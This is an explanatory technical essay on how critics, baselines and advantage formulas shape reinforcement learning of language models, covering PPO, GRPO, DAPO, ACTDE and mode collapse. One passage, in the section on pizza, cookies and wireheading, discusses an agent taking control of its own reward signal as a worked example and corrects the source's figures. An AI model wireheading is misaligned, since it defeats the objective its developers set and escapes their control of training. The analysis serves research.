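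The size of a critic's errors is a poor guide to how much they harm learning. Suppose picking up the sock leads to a state worth 5 and driving past leads to one worth 3. Estimates of 6.5 and 4.5 are both too high by 1.5, but the difference between them is right, so the average update at $\lambda = 0$ is correct. Estimates of 3.5 and 4.5 are also off by 1.5 each, but they make driving past look better. Vaswani, Kazemi and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Aware Actor-Critic with Function Approximation and Theoretical Guarantees*, point out that critics usually learn by minimising the TD error, which may have little to do with helping the actor get a high reward. They prove that, in simple bandit examples, a critic trained to help the actor works better than one trained on squared error.

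Some error is hard to avoid while the policy is changing. *Direct Advantage Estimation*, by Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, describes a series of states in which going up earns 1, going down earns 0, and neither choice affects which state comes next. With ten choices left, a policy that goes up half the time can expect to earn 5. If it learns always to go up, it can expect 10, and the critic has to relearn its estimates even though going up still earns exactly 1 more than going down. In a simplified version of Breakout, Pan and colleagues found that $Q$ changed more than the advantage did between updates. They propose learning the advantage directly from the returns, and this method beat GAE in most of the environments they tested.

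### How accurate are critics in practice?

Researchers can check a language model's critic unusually well because the model can continue any half-written answer. They sample many continuations from the same point and use the average reward as a reference for that point's value.

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) compared a PPO critic's estimates on mathematics problems with reference values computed from 256 continuations per reasoning step. For DeepSeekMath 7B, the larger of their two models, the share of estimates within 0.05 of the reference started low and rose to 65% during training. The critic often gave high estimates to partial solutions that almost never succeeded, and its errors grew as the answer went on. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic did little better than chance at ranking the best one highest for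 most of training.

The 65% figure makes the critic look slightly worse than it is. When the true chance of success is 0.5, an average over 256 samples has a standard error of about 0.03, so even a perfect critic would miss the 0.05 tolerance about one time in nine. Sampling noise doesn't explain the critic's poor ranking, though, since averages over just nine continuations reliably identified the best step.

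The same critics looked well trained by the standard measure, explained variance, scoring between 0.7 and 0.9. Both results can hold at once. Suppose the model solves half of the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that recognises only which half a problem belongs to has an explained variance of 0.81, but it gives every possible next step in a problem the same estimate.

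To see whether the errors mattered, Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the critic's estimates with averages over nine fresh continuations. Test accuracy rose on both models and both problem sets. The new version matched PPO's best result with 9 times fewer updates on the smaller model and 2.8 times fewer on the larger one. Since the rest of PPO was unchanged, this is good evidence that the critic's errors had been worsening PPO's results.

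A wrong critic can also change the policy's style. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 32B to reason at length about competition mathematics. A rule-based verifier scored only the final answer, giving 1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong, so the reward did not directly favour short responses. But under ordinary PPO, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

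Yuan and colleagues traced this to a common shortcut, starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give fragments lower scores. The copied critic's estimates therefore rose as each answer went on, which biased the advantages of early tokens upward. They infer that this bias shortened the answers. Their remedy supports the inference, since the length no longer collapsed when they first trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy.

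They also used separate values of $\lambda$ for the policy and the critic. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward hardly reaches the critic's training targets for early tokens, so they set the critic's $\lambda$ to 1. With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) was as follows.

| Method | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 |
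| Pretrained critic, no separate $\lambda$ | 29.4 |
| Pretrained critic, separate $\lambda$ | 41.9 |

With the critic's $\lambda$ at 1, policy $\lambda$ values of 0.95 and 0.99 scored 41.3 and 41.9, but a value of 1, which removes the bias altogether, scored only 29.4. The run that scored 29.4 also matches the middle row of the table on two other scores, so they may be the same run. If so, the rise from 5.6 reflects the change in $\lambda$ as well as the pretraining.

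Yuan and colleagues' claim that using an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient is too strong. Their derivation removes the estimate for the current state, which acts as a baseline, but leaves in the estimates for later states. As the detour example shows, those estimates bias the gradient when $\lambda$ is below 1.

Research from 2026 suggests that poor critics remain common. *Hista and Numca* (2026) compares critics' estimates with large samples of continuations and reports that PPO's estimates regularly collapse to a simple baseline. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls a similar pattern "value flattening": the critic gives nearly the same value throughout an answer. It finds this in both Qwen3-4B-Base and a small artificial task, where the effect grows with the number of states. This happens partly because, when reward comes only at the end, every token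 in a sampled answer has the same return as its training target, so a critic can fit its data fairly well by predicting the same value for every token in an answer.

*Privy to the Foil* (2026), which also used 256 continuations, found that a PPO critic's error generally grew as the answer went on. At the last position tested, the critic ordered pairs of partial answers correctly about 78% of the time, compared with 94% for the paper's redesigned critic and 50% for guessing. Picking the best of several partial answers was harder. On a scale from 0% for chance to 100% for perfect choice, the PPO critic scored about 15% and the redesigned one about 50%.

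Flat or wrong estimates matter even at $\lambda = 1$, where they cause no bias. The advantage of each token is then $R - \hat V(s_t)$, so differences within one answer come only from the critic. Suppose an answer is correct ($R = 1$), and the true chance of success rose from 0.4 to 0.8 between two points. The advantages should be 0.6 and 0.2, but if the critic's estimates fell from 0.8 to 0.4, they would be 0.2 and 0.6. *TPPO* (2026) proves that this reversal occurs whenever the critic's estimate and the reference move in opposite directions. The error averages out across many samples, but any single update still gives more credit to the wrong part of the answer.

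Better critics seem possible. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) finds that critics that generate their estimates have lower errors than those that output a number directly, at every model size tested. It also qualifies the 2025 result, because the lead of Yuan and colleagues' method over critic-free training shrank until it was marginal. Most of these measurements come from mathematics and fairly small open models, so they are weaker evidence about critics for conversation or robotics.

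### Two readings of the TD error

"Better than the critic expected" can mean either the gap between the critic's old estimate and its new target, or how far learning moves the estimate, divided by the step size. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, call these the explicit and the implicit TD error. They are equal for a critic stored as a table. For example, if the target is 1 above the estimate and the step size is 0.1, the estimate moves by 0.1, and dividing by 0.1 gives 1.

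For a linear critic that learns from one sample at a time, the implicit error is the explicit error times the squared length of the feature vector. With features of 1 and 2, the implicit error is five times as large. Neural networks have no such simple rule, and learning from a batch complicates the relation further because each sample also changes the estimates for others. Rojas and Lee measured the gap between the two errors on a pendulum task and on Breakout. The gap was larger with more nonlinear networks and shrank as learning settled.

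Policy-gradient programs normally use the explicit error as the advantage, so how strongly an outcome reinforces an action differs from how much the critic learns from it. When Rojas and Lee used the implicit error instead in a simulated running task, the average reward over eight runs was slightly higher than with the explicit error. They argue that the implicit error must have the right sign because the critic raises its estimate after a good outcome. This can fail for a single sample in a batch, since the other samples may push the estimate for that sample down.

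### Which value estimate drives the update?

Training a language model can involve a critic's output, a reward model's score, and activity inside the policy that tracks the chance of success. Only the critic's output and the reward appear in the GAE formula, so their direct effects can be calculated from it. With $\lambda = 0.95$, raising the critic's estimate for one state by 0.1 lowers the advantage of the action taken there by 0.1. It raises the advantage of the previous action by 0.005, and of the one before that by 0.00475.

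A reward model can influence training through the final reward, the critic's training targets, or the critic's starting weights. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, it did so only through the starting weights. The verifier supplied all the reward and the reward model scored nothing during the run, but the reward model still influenced the early updates because the critic began as a copy of it.

Value-like activity inside the policy can affect which answers the model writes, and therefore which samples training reinforces. It can also affect the score, which backpropagation computes from the network's activity. But it is not itself a term in the formula, so it is not the multiplier.

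When the actor and critic share layers, as the original PPO paper allows, training the critic can also change the policy directly, without going through the advantage or the score. Suppose the robot's network has a shared unit with an activity of 1, which feeds the critic with a weight of 1 and the logit for picking up the sock with a weight of 2. The robot drives past the sock and gets a return 1 higher than the critic's estimate. With a step size of 0.1, an update on the critic's loss (half the squared error) can raise the unit's activity by 0.1. This raises the logit for picking up the sock by 0.2, although the robot did not pick it up.

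A critic can also read the policy's internal features without changing them. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) argues that critics for language models fail partly because their representations do not match how the policy uses earlier text. In its experiments, a standard critic had negative explained variance, meaning its predictions were worse than always predicting the average, while a critic aligned with the policy's computation tracked its target. When a critic reads the policy's features, a value signal among them could influence the advantage.

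### Looking for value signals inside networks

An early study, *Understanding RL Vision*, examined an agent trained to play the platform game CoinRun. It grouped the network's activity into features that detect objects in the game, then estimated how much each contributed to the value function and the policy. In one failure, an obstacle was temporarily hidden from view. In other cases, the network "hallucinated" a feature that was not there. If a false detection raised the value estimate during training, it would also raise the TD error for the action that led to that state.

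Later studies have looked for value and prediction-error signals in language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a simple two-choice game by trial and error, with the history of play in its prompt. They found a feature whose activity correlated at 0.58 with the TD error of a standard learning algorithm. Switching it off made the model play worse, while switching off an unrelated feature did not make its choices less like the algorithm's. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the feature affected learning within the prompt, not training.

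Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to predict a language model's success from its internal activity, and found that fewer than 1% of the neurons, which they call "value neurons", were enough. They also found "dopamine neurons" that track changes in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, they set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. Accuracy on mathematics problems, averaged over the four layers tested, fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, compared with 74.6% after zeroing the same number of random neurons. Zeroing value neurons in one of these layers hardly changed performance on two tests of factual recall.

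These results suggest that value neurons matter for reasoning, but they do not show that the model uses those neurons as estimates of value. Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary and note that the neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activity, so removing them could be disruptive for other reasons. They also intervened while the model was answering, not while a program was computing an update.

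An experiment on training would have to change one signal and hold the others fixed. Researchers could record a batch of answers with their advantages, then compute the weight update twice, once normally and once with the value neurons held at their average activity. The advantages would be identical, so any difference between the updates would come from the score. Repeating the test with control neurons that are equally important for reasoning would show whether value neurons specifically affect what training strengthens.

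To test the critic's effect, researchers could copy a policy and its critic, then raise one critic's estimates whenever the robot is holding a sock. Both copies would then train on the same rewards. With $\lambda$ below 1, the altered copy should learn to pick up socks more often, but at $\lambda = 1$ the change should have no average effect on the first update. If the actor and critic share layers, researchers should run another pair in which the critic's loss can't change those layers, so that any remaining difference in behaviour must come through the advantage.

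## Can one kind of reward strengthen a behaviour without limit?

In a simple bandit, one kind of reward can keep strengthening a behaviour forever, though each increase takes longer than the last. Turner and Einhorn blame the advantage formula for this and want a single situation to supply only a finite amount of reinforcement. They worry about *mode collapse*, in which a policy puts nearly all its probability on one output or a few.

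### A baseline that follows the last outcome

In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, the model that writes "wedding" (reward 1) or "party" (reward 0.5) starts out equally likely to write either. Turner and Einhorn simplify its training in two ways. They add the advantage directly to the logit of the word the model wrote, instead of multiplying it by the score. They also start the critic's estimate at 0 and set its learning rate to 1, so each update sets the estimate to the latest reward.

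| Episode | Word | Critic's estimate beforehand | Advantage | Chance of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "wedding" | 0 | +1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | "party" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.82 |
| 3 | "party" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 4 | "wedding" | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.88 |

When the model switches from "party" to "wedding", the critic predicts a reward of only 0.5, so the logit for "wedding" rises by another 0.5. When the model switches back, the logit for "party" falls by 0.5. Repeating a word changes neither logit. After the first episode, the gap between the two logits therefore widens by 0.5 at every switch. The model never stops switching altogether, so the gap grows without limit and the probability of "wedding" approaches 1.

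Turner and Einhorn argue that training a model away from "party" can be a problem even though "wedding" is the better word. The developer might really want stories about a party at Chuck E. Cheese, and might give a reward of 2 for one. A model that already avoids "party" may never write such a story and receive that reward.

### How fast does the gap grow?

The exact softmax gradient also widens the gap forever. Let $g$ be the logit of "wedding" minus the logit of "party", and $p$ the probability of "wedding". The advantages are $0.5(1-p)$ and $-0.5p$. Each logit changes by its word's probability times its advantage, so with a step size of 1 the gap grows at the rate

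$$\frac{dg}{dt} = p \cdot 0.5(1-p) + (1-p)\cdot 0.5p = p(1-p)$$

If the odds start even, the solution is $e^g - e^{-g} + 2g = t$. For large $t$ the first term dominates, so $g \approx \ln t$.

| Steps | Logit gap | Chance of "party" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 13% |
| 100 | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |

Ten times as much training adds only about 2.3 to the gap. The growth slows because "wedding" scores above average only if the model sometimes writes "party", which it does less and less often.

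Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same kind of equation for any number of outcomes. They then say that the log of the probability ratio grows linearly, so the ratio grows exponentially. That does not follow in this example, because linear growth would require a roughly constant advantage, and the advantage of "wedding" shrinks towards zero as the word's probability approaches 1.

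### Is the moving baseline to blame?

A commenter on *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* thought Turner and Einhorn had misdiagnosed the problem. The commenter argued that the true advantage does not oscillate, and that the oscillation comes from estimating an average with a constant learning rate. The commenter blamed mode collapse on insufficient exploration rather than oscillation, because the program updates only on what the policy has already tried. Turner replied that advantage is defined relative to a policy, so it can oscillate as the policy changes, and he still thought oscillation caused the collapse in his example.

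The arithmetic supports the commenter on oscillation, which affects the timing of the gap's increases but not their average size. Under Turner and Einhorn's rule, the model switches words in a fraction $2p(1-p)$ of episodes, provided the policy changes little from one episode to the next. Each switch adds 0.5 to the gap, so the gap grows by $p(1-p)$ per episode on average, as it does under the softmax gradient. Replacing their jumping critic with one that always outputs the true value gives the same average growth if we still add advantages directly to logits.

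Turner guessed in a footnote that a decaying learning rate would probably stop the endless growth. Suppose the critic's learning rate decays so that its estimate is the average of all rewards so far. Once the model has written "party" $n$ times in $t$ episodes, that average is $1 - 0.5n/t$, so "wedding" has an advantage of $0.5n/t$. The advantage shrinks, but the sum of $1/t$ over all episodes is infinite, so the logit still grows without bound.

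In the bandit, the gap diverges even though the model tries both words infinitely often, so insufficient exploration does not explain the growth either. The gap diverges because the policy with the highest expected reward always writes "wedding", and no finite logit can represent that policy. Exploration matters more in the Chuck E. Cheese case, where the model settles on one sentence before it has found a better one. Plain policy gradient has the same fault, so the advantage formula is less central to the problem than Turner and Einhorn suggest.

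### Subtracting Q instead of V

Their remedy is the *action-conditioned TD error*, or ACTDE, which replaces the last term of the advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big] - Q(s,a)$$

Turner wanted a signal closer to a reward prediction error, so the program now compares an outcome with what the critic predicted for the action rather than for the state. If the model chooses to write "party", a reward of 0.5 is not lower than the critic predicted.

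In the same four episodes, with both $Q$ estimates starting at 0 and a learning rate of 1, the first "wedding" adds 1 to its logit and the first "party" adds 0.5. The critic then predicts both rewards correctly, so the last two episodes change nothing. The model's probability of writing "wedding" stays at $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{0.5})$, or about 0.62.

We can see why it stops by following the two updates together. After each sample, the logit changes by $\eta\,(r-Q)$ and the critic's estimate by $\alpha\,(r-Q)$, where $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are the policy's and critic's step sizes. The two changes always have the ratio $\eta/\alpha$. By the time the critic has learned the reward, the policy is

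$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{\alpha}\big(r(a) - Q_0(a)\big)\Big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $Q_0$ the critic's starting estimate. With both step sizes at 1 and $Q_0$ at 0, this is the starting policy multiplied by $e^{r(a)}$ and rescaled. Another commenter asked whether ACTDE amounts to predicting each action's reward and turning the predictions into probabilities. Turner agreed that in a table it does, if the starting policy is uniform.

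Under ACTDE, the policy thus learns only from the critic's errors. If developers first trained the critic to accuracy, which fixed PPO in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, an ACTDE policy in this bandit would learn nothing. If the critic began by expecting 0.5 from "wedding" and 0 from "party", both logits would rise by 0.5 and the model would stay at even odds. The differences between these runs would persist however long training continued, although their rewards are identical. This strongly supports the outcome claim, but it depends on an action-dependent baseline without the correction that would keep the average gradient unbiased.

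### The same endpoint as a KL penalty

Developers of language models commonly restrain training with a penalty on the KL divergence between the current policy and a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The divergence is $\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$, which is zero when the two policies match and grows as they separate. Training then maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

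where $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the optimum. Add a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative with respect to $\pi(a)$ to zero:

$$r(a) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

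With $\beta = 1$, this is exactly where ACTDE stops in the bandit. For the two words, always writing "wedding" gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 0.31. Writing each word half the time scores 0.75, and ACTDE's 62% "wedding" scores 0.78, the maximum. The weight of 1 comes from the step sizes Turner and Einhorn chose. In general the weight is $\alpha/\eta$, so a critic that learns slowly relative to the policy acts like a weak penalty.

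*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory, where Todorov and Kappen derived it independently in the 2000s. A KL penalty pulls the policy back whenever something moves it off the optimum, whereas ACTDE's updates are zero once its critic predicts every reward, wherever the policy is. This difference could matter in a neural network, where an update for one situation also shifts the logits in others.

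The equivalence also shows why the weight $\beta$ is hard to choose. Suppose an answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model starts out right 1% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, training can multiply the odds of a right answer by at most $e$, which raises its probability to about 2.7%. A developer would want a much smaller $\beta$, but a small $\beta$ brings back mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that at a commonly used weight of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equal answers about $10^{43}$ times as likely.

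*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts qualitatively that if a network cannot represent the ideal policy, a small $\beta$ pushes training towards policies that nearly always give one answer.

### Pizza, cookies and wireheading

A finite limit is useful when rewards are close together. If pizza earns a reward of 10 and cookies earn 11, ordinary policy gradient ends up choosing cookies every time. ACTDE, starting from equal probabilities, settles at 27% pizza and 73% cookies.

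Turner and Einhorn also consider *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The reward is 10 for pizza and 100 for wireheading, and the policy starts out wireheading 99% of the time. They give the ACTDE endpoint as about 0.02% pizza and 99.98% wireheading, but these figures don't follow from the stated rewards. The logit gap grows by 90, which divides the odds of pizza by $e^{90}$. Pizza's final probability is therefore about $8 \times 10^{-42}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-40}$ if the policy starts from even odds. To end at 0.02% from their starting point, the reward difference would have to be about 3.9.

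With the corrected numbers, the finite limit gives no practical protection and may even make matters worse. Under ACTDE with unit step sizes, a single wireheading episode adds 100 to the wireheading logit, and the policy would practically never try pizza again. The exact softmax gradient has no limit, but after a million steps of size 1 it would still leave pizza a chance of about one in 180 million.

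Other readers made the opposite objection, that some behaviours *should* disappear completely. One described a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for potentially injuring a co-worker. Starting from even odds, ACTDE would converge to a policy that risks injury about once in 24,000 choices. Another pointed out that if we know which option is best, an agent that keeps randomising will keep losing reward. Turner replied that he does not treat reward as a statement of what is best, and that an AI can reason correctly without infinite reinforcement of that reasoning.

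### The prisoner's dilemma experiment

Einhorn tested ACTDE on minGPT, a small transformer, reduced to 3 layers and a vocabulary of two tokens, "cooperate" and "defect". The model saw the history of moves and played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting after cooperating earned 2, cooperating after cooperating 0.5, defecting after defecting −0.74, and cooperating after defecting −1.76. Each move of delay cut a reward's value by about half, which made alternating the best strategy. After a cooperative move, alternating had a discounted return of 1.49, compared with 1.26 for always defecting and 1.00 for always cooperating.

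PPO learned to alternate almost immediately and did nothing else afterwards. ACTDE learned a mixture that varied between runs. Averaged over 10 trials, its probability of alternating rose above 0.9, then drifted down to roughly 0.7 by 10,000 epochs. The bandit analysis suggests an endpoint of a softmax over the strategies' average returns, which would put this probability at about 0.42. A uniform mixture would put it at 0.33. After trying a second set of rewards, Turner and Einhorn leaned towards the view that ACTDE was slowly approaching the uniform mixture. The model would then eventually lose what it had learned from the rewards, which they said would be disappointing.

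The experiment shows that ACTDE can avoid collapse in a small network for thousands of epochs. It does not confirm the predicted endpoint. It also does not show that collapse is harmful, because the task has a single best strategy, which PPO found. The results also changed with implementation details, such as whether the program rescaled the advantages and which loss it used for the critic. Einhorn tried to compare the two methods on language models playing text adventures, but the models could not learn the games. Turner had not analysed tables with more than one state, and thought logits might still grow forever in them.

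### Does this explain mode collapse in language models?

When Turner drafted the argument, he thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) caused mode collapse in language models. When he published it, he wrote that empirical evidence had made him think RLHF was less responsible, but that he stood by the theory under its assumptions.

The suspicion came largely from *Mysteries of mode collapse*, in which the forum user janus reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number between 0 and 100. The base model spread its answers fairly evenly. janus first attributed the difference to RLHF, then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples. OpenAI did use RLHF on its successor, text-davinci-003, which did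 not collapse onto 97. The latter post suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF may preserve variety.

That evidence comes from only a few prompts, and the post notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 report shows lower-entropy answers after RLHF. One commenter found that text-davinci-003 wrote a far narrower range of poetry than its predecessor. The commenter also objected that measuring the spread of next-token probabilities can miss the kind of collapse that matters. For example, a model might have many ways to continue each sentence and still end every story at a wedding party.

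### Equal rewards and later remedies

Sinha and colleagues identify a form of collapse that can occur between equally rewarded outcomes. Because the exact gradient multiplies each advantage by the action's probability, the more common of two equally good outcomes gets the larger update. If those are the only two outcomes, both advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. But if three outcomes have rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and start with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the ratio between the two good ones rises while training is eliminating the worst. It goes from 2:1 to about 70:1 over 10,000 average steps of size 1, and it keeps rising. ACTDE would leave the ratio at 2:1. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum under a KL penalty of any weight would also preserve it.

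In a grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues, 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another, and both goals gave the same reward. The model found both goals early on, but after training using GRPO with an entropy bonus, it went to the first nearly every time. Their remedy is to divide each reward by the estimated probability of its outcome. In a bandit, this makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards, which gives 67% "wedding" in one example, and 9% pizza and 91% wireheading in the other. Unlike ACTDE's endpoint, these proportions change if the designer adds a constant to every reward.

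They then trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, on puzzles with many valid answers, and measured the share of valid answers its samples covered. Both methods in the table included a KL penalty.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with rewards divided by outcome probability |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good answers that the reference model seldom gives, so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum under the KL penalty. Neither team tests ACTDE, although Turner and Einhorn had asked for someone to try it on a language model. But both teams' results show that changing the number that multiplies the score can preserve variety in a language model. Both methods change the reward before computing any advantage, and Sinha and colleagues say that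 theirs does not apply directly to methods with a learned critic, such as PPO.

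## What have experiments on language models shown?

Language models are convenient for testing the update and outcome claims because a program can sample many answers to one prompt and check each automatically. Developers call training on these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In mathematics, a script compares the final answer with the known solution and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers can keep that reward and change only how the program turns it into a multiplier.

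### Eight answers to one prompt

GRPO has no critic. For each prompt, the program samples a group of $G$ answers, scores them, and gives every token of answer $i$ the same advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the group has eight answers and only one is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the population standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct answer gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331 = +2.65$ and each wrong one gets $-0.38$.

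| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Strength of the group's update | Strength without dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns use an identity from *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. When rewards are 0 or 1, the update from a group equals the standard deviation of its rewards times the difference between the average score (the gradient of the log-probability) of the correct answers and that of the wrong ones. If the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, this difference is multiplied by the standard deviation squared.

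When all eight answers are correct, every reward is 1 and the numerator is zero for each answer. The standard deviation is also zero, but programs add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Plain REINFORCE would have made all eight answers more likely.

GRPO's advantages also don't depend on the level or scale of the reward. Using rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, or multiplying every reward by ten, doesn't change them. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the definition of the standard deviation does matter slightly. Dividing by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when computing the variance would change the advantage of 2.65 to 2.47.

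This evidence supports the update claim, but it is also compatible with ordinary gradient ascent on expected reward. If a model solves a prompt 90% of the time, about 43% of its groups of eight attempts will be entirely correct. Training on raw reward would raise the success rate slightly with each such group, on average, whereas a model trained with the group mean subtracted learns only from mixed groups. The two methods still have the same average update, up to a constant factor, as long as the mean-subtracted rewards aren't also divided by their spread.

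### Discarding groups without contrast

As a model improves, more of its groups are entirely correct and contribute nothing, so each batch contains less usable data. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with "dynamic sampling", which discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups.

They trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per prompt, and tested it on the 2024 AIME. The changes are cumulative.

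| Training method | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + a higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + a gradual penalty for overlong answers | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + discarding uniform groups | 50 |

The final score was higher than the 47 that DeepSeek had reported for the same base model, and training took half as many steps. The penalty for overlong answers changes the reward function, so its row is not evidence about the multiplier.

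Discarding uniform groups brought the largest gain, 8 points, but this is weak evidence for the outcome claim. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update. Replacing them adds usable data to each step, so the update is larger and less noisy. Each prompt keeps the same relative influence on the average update, because a prompt that often produces uniform groups is discarded correspondingly often. Plain ascent on expected reward with a bigger batch should have much the same effect, and Yu and colleagues report that the run with dynamic sampling reached the same performance faster. They give one score per method, so some of the 8 points may be chance.

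*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that the extra samples require additional computation. But Yu and colleagues found that total training time hardly changed, partly because a few very long answers usually take up most of the generation time.

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Gao, 2025) tested a related filter with a different algorithm. Removing the problems that a 3-billion-parameter model failed in all eight initial attempts shortened the main training stage by 28%. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, was slightly higher than without the filter.

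### Dividing by the spread and by the length

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO has two biases. One comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives more weight to very easy or very hard questions. The other comes from dividing each answer's loss by its number of tokens. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), removes both divisions.

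*What Broke & Why* (2026) overstates the first bias when it claims that GRPO gives its largest advantages to almost decided prompts and very little weight to contested ones. In a group split 7–1, only the single odd answer gets a larger advantage than the answers in a group split 4–4, at 2.65 compared with 1.00. The average size of the advantages is 0.66 in the 7–1 group and 1.00 in the 4–4 group. The 4–4 group also has the stronger update with or without division by the spread, although the division reduces its lead from a factor of 2.3 to a factor of 1.5.

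Researchers disagree about whether to remove the division. Lambert notes that Dr. GRPO gives less weight to hard questions on which only one or two answers succeed, and the model may have the most to learn from these. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* argues that the division adapts the step size to each prompt, and reports more stable training on synthetic tasks and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

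Comparisons between the two versions also have to account for differences in step size. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that not dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages about three times smaller when one answer in eight is correct. Rewards of 0 and 1 never have a standard deviation above 0.5, so dropping the division can't make their advantages larger, although Lambert writes that it scales the advantage up.

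Dividing by the spread changes which function of the success rate training maximises, as explained in the earlier discussion of biased averages. Both functions are highest when the model solves every prompt every time, so if each prompt had its own weights, training would move toward the same success rates with or without the division. The final success rates can differ when prompts share weights and the model can't solve them all. This resembles the outcome claim, but the difference comes from a change of objective, whereas the outcome claim concerns the baseline or critic.

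The length bias departs more clearly from the reward function, which depends only on correctness. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38, each token's share of the penalty is 0.0019 when the answer is 200 tokens long and 0.00019 when it is 2,000 tokens long. Training therefore favours longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the correct ones.

Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer and kept the model's reasoning performance. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, so this comparison can't separate their effects. But in one step of their experiment, Yu and colleagues changed only the averaging over tokens. They also found that answer length grew in a healthier way, although the score rose by just 1 point.

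We would expect longer wrong answers from ascent on a modified reward but not from ascent on the stated one, because dividing an answer's multiplier by its length is equivalent to reducing the penalty for long mistakes. The critics in Yuan and colleagues' experiments had a similar effect in the opposite direction, making answers shorter. In both cases, someone who knew only that correct answers were rewarded would have mispredicted the length of the model's answers.

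### Training only on wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers per prompt. They gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers a reward of −1. One version of the training updated the model only on its correct answers, and the other only on its wrong ones.

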